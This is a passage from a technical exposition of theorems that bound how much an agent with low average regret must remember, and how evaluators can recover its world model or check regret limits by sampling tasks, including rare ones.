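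These results concern individual predictions. If the predictions also follow a fixed linear rule from one step to the next, an observer can recover the rule with the same kind of bet. The observer must query the agent after several histories that lead to different enough predictions, because the error can be very large when the predictions are nearly alike. Nayebi expects the method to suit restricted tasks that an evaluator can reset.

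### What the memory must keep apart

Another of Nayebi's theorems limits how often the agent's memory can merge histories that call for different answers. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the better answer to some test is "yes" after one and "no" after the other, each by a margin of at least γ. If the memory is the same after both histories, the agent is equally likely to answer "yes" after either. Its probabilities of being wrong then add up to 1, so its average regret over the two is at least c(γ)/2. If the overall average regret is δ, the memory can therefore merge such histories in at most 2δ/c(γ) of the draws, or 3.5 percent with the numbers above.

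Unlike the result in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, this one does not require low regret in every environment. But it averages regret over pairs of histories, counting both members of a pair equally even if one is far more common in ordinary use. An agent can therefore have low average regret in ordinary use but high regret on this measure.

Bennett (2026), in *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting*, gives an exact formula for the regret that a given memory makes unavoidable. This regret equals the smallest total weight of cases one would have to delete so that the same bet was always right for the same memory and test. The weight of a case is its probability multiplied by the regret from betting wrongly in it.

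For example, suppose an agent's memory does not distinguish between two histories that call for opposite bets, and a wrong bet adds 0.2 to its regret. If the histories are equally likely, its average regret is 0.1 whichever bet it makes. If their probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.0001, the agent can always make the bet that suits the common history, and its average regret is only 0.00002, so remembering which history occurred would gain it almost nothing.

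### Rare tasks under average regret

The same calculation applies to any rare task. Suppose a bet occurs with probability w, the wrong choice loses g, and the agent makes the wrong choice with probability v. The bet adds wgv to the average regret. No other task can add a negative amount, so wgv ≤ δ, which gives

v ≤ δ/(wg)

The table uses g = 0.2 and δ = 0.01.

| Probability of the bet (w) | Largest probability of a wrong choice |
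|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 or less | no limit |

At w = 0.0001 the formula gives 500. The average regret would have to be at most 0.00001, a thousand times smaller, to limit wrong choices on that bet to one half. Only a δ of zero requires the agent to choose correctly on every bet that has positive probability, as the 1970 regulator must act correctly in every rare state.

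A greater variety of tasks does not remove this limitation, because each new task takes probability from the others. Consider 1,000 different bets, each with g = 0.2. If they are equally likely, a δ of 0.01 allows the agent to be wrong every time on 50 of them. The agent must be mostly right across the collection, though it could be wrong about any particular bet. Now suppose that 20 of the bets together have probability 0.999 and the other 980 share the remaining 0.001. An agent that is always wrong about those 980 has an average regret of only 0.0002 from them. The tasks are equally varied in both cases, but in the second the agent needs to know almost nothing about 98 percent of them.

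Nayebi obtains a similar result for tests that fall into separate blocks. The limit on merged histories within a block is the earlier limit, 2δ/c(γ), divided by the block's probability. With γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the result sets no limit for a block with a probability below 3.5 percent. Nayebi calls this result "informational modularity". It shows that memory must retain the distinctions that each block tests, but not that the agent must store them in separate modules.

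A distribution can cover environments instead of tasks. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* starts from a uniform distribution over all possible environments and derives how much information an optimal policy for a single goal gives about the actual one. With n states and m actions, the policy gives n log₂ m bits, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. This is the most that a table with one action per state can hold, and far too little to specify the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities. The policy would be even less informative under a distribution in which the same action was nearly always best.

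### Limiting how often the agent does badly

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) limit how often the agent may do badly. On a random task, the probability that the agent's regret exceeds ζ is less than β, where regret is the best possible probability of completing the task minus the agent's own probability. An affordance is a state-action pair in which the action reliably has its intended result. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is beside the block, but not when the hand is across the room.

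The agent is deterministic, and the observer again asks it to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" successes in N attempts. If β is below one half, the error in each recovered transition probability exceeds φ + ε with probability at most

aᴺᵋ/(1 − a), where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(N(1 − ζ))) and a = 2√(β(1 − β))

With N = 100, ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, φ is 0.055. If ε is 0.03, the probability of an error above 0.085 is at most about 1 percent. The proof bounds overestimates and underestimates separately, so 2 percent is a safer bound. If β is 0.1 instead, the formula gives a bound of 54 percent for the same ε, before any doubling to cover both kinds of error.

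The method looks for the switching point that best fits the agent's answers at all thresholds, so it tolerates a few mistakes if they are scattered among correct answers. Khetarpal and colleagues assume that the agent breaks the regret limit on each task with probability at most β, independently of its performance on other tasks. This assumption is much stronger than a limit on the probability of failing a randomly chosen task. An agent could fail every task about 1 percent of the transitions and still satisfy the weaker limit, but the observer would then have no correct answers about those transitions.

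Independence seems unlikely for real agents, because one piece of missing knowledge can cause failures on many related tasks. The maze agent that Lu and colleagues tested was reliable at some transitions and got stuck at others. Assuming independence also hides the problem of rare tasks, because it rules out an agent that always fails on the same few.

The recovered model covers only the actions the agent can use successfully. It includes what happens when the robot picks up a block within reach, but the theorem does not require the robot to know what would happen if it tried to move a block with another on top of it. This omission is reasonable for planning, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether the agent can predict the results of its mistakes.

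Khetarpal and colleagues also report experiments in which a language model predicts the results of a robot's actions on a tabletop. With three blocks, a search over all actions found no reward within its limit of four simulations, while a search over afforded actions needed 2.75 simulations on average. These experiments show that a partial model can make planning more efficient, but they do not test the theorem, because the researchers supplied the language model and described the robot's basic abilities to it in a prompt.

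### Checking the assumptions on a real agent

An evaluator can sample tasks to check whether the share on which an agent exceeds its regret limit is small enough. If the agent stays within the limit on 300 independently drawn tasks, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it exceeds the limit on less than 1 percent of tasks from the same distribution. Random sampling can also estimate average regret without running every goal in the family.

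Measuring regret still requires knowing the best achievable performance, which evaluators can usually calculate only in a simulator. Without it, they can use the failure rate as an upper bound on average regret. The best chance of success is never above 1, so an agent that succeeds on 99 percent of tasks has an average regret of at most 0.01. This bound doesn't help with nearly even bets, because even the best agent often loses them.

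A random sample of tasks cannot confirm that an agent stays within a limit on every task. A sample of 300 has a 97 percent chance of missing a task that is drawn with probability 0.0001, and an even chance of including it takes about 6,900 draws. One clear failure is enough to refute such a limit. The agents that Richens and colleagues trained broke every useful limit of this kind, yet an observer could still recover a fairly accurate model from those with low average regret. Nayebi's theorem makes this result less surprising, though its average is over a different set of goals.

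An average is therefore much easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task. An evaluator can restore part of that guarantee by testing rare tasks more often than they occur in use. Suppose a building's controller faces a power cut in one of every 10,000 tasks, and a wrong response has a regret of 0.2. If power cuts make up half of the test, an average regret of 0.01 means that the controller responds wrongly to at most 10 percent of them. The other tasks then make up only half of the test, so the same average allows more errors on them. The evaluator also has to know in advance that power cuts are possible, because a task nobody has thought of has probability zero in the test.
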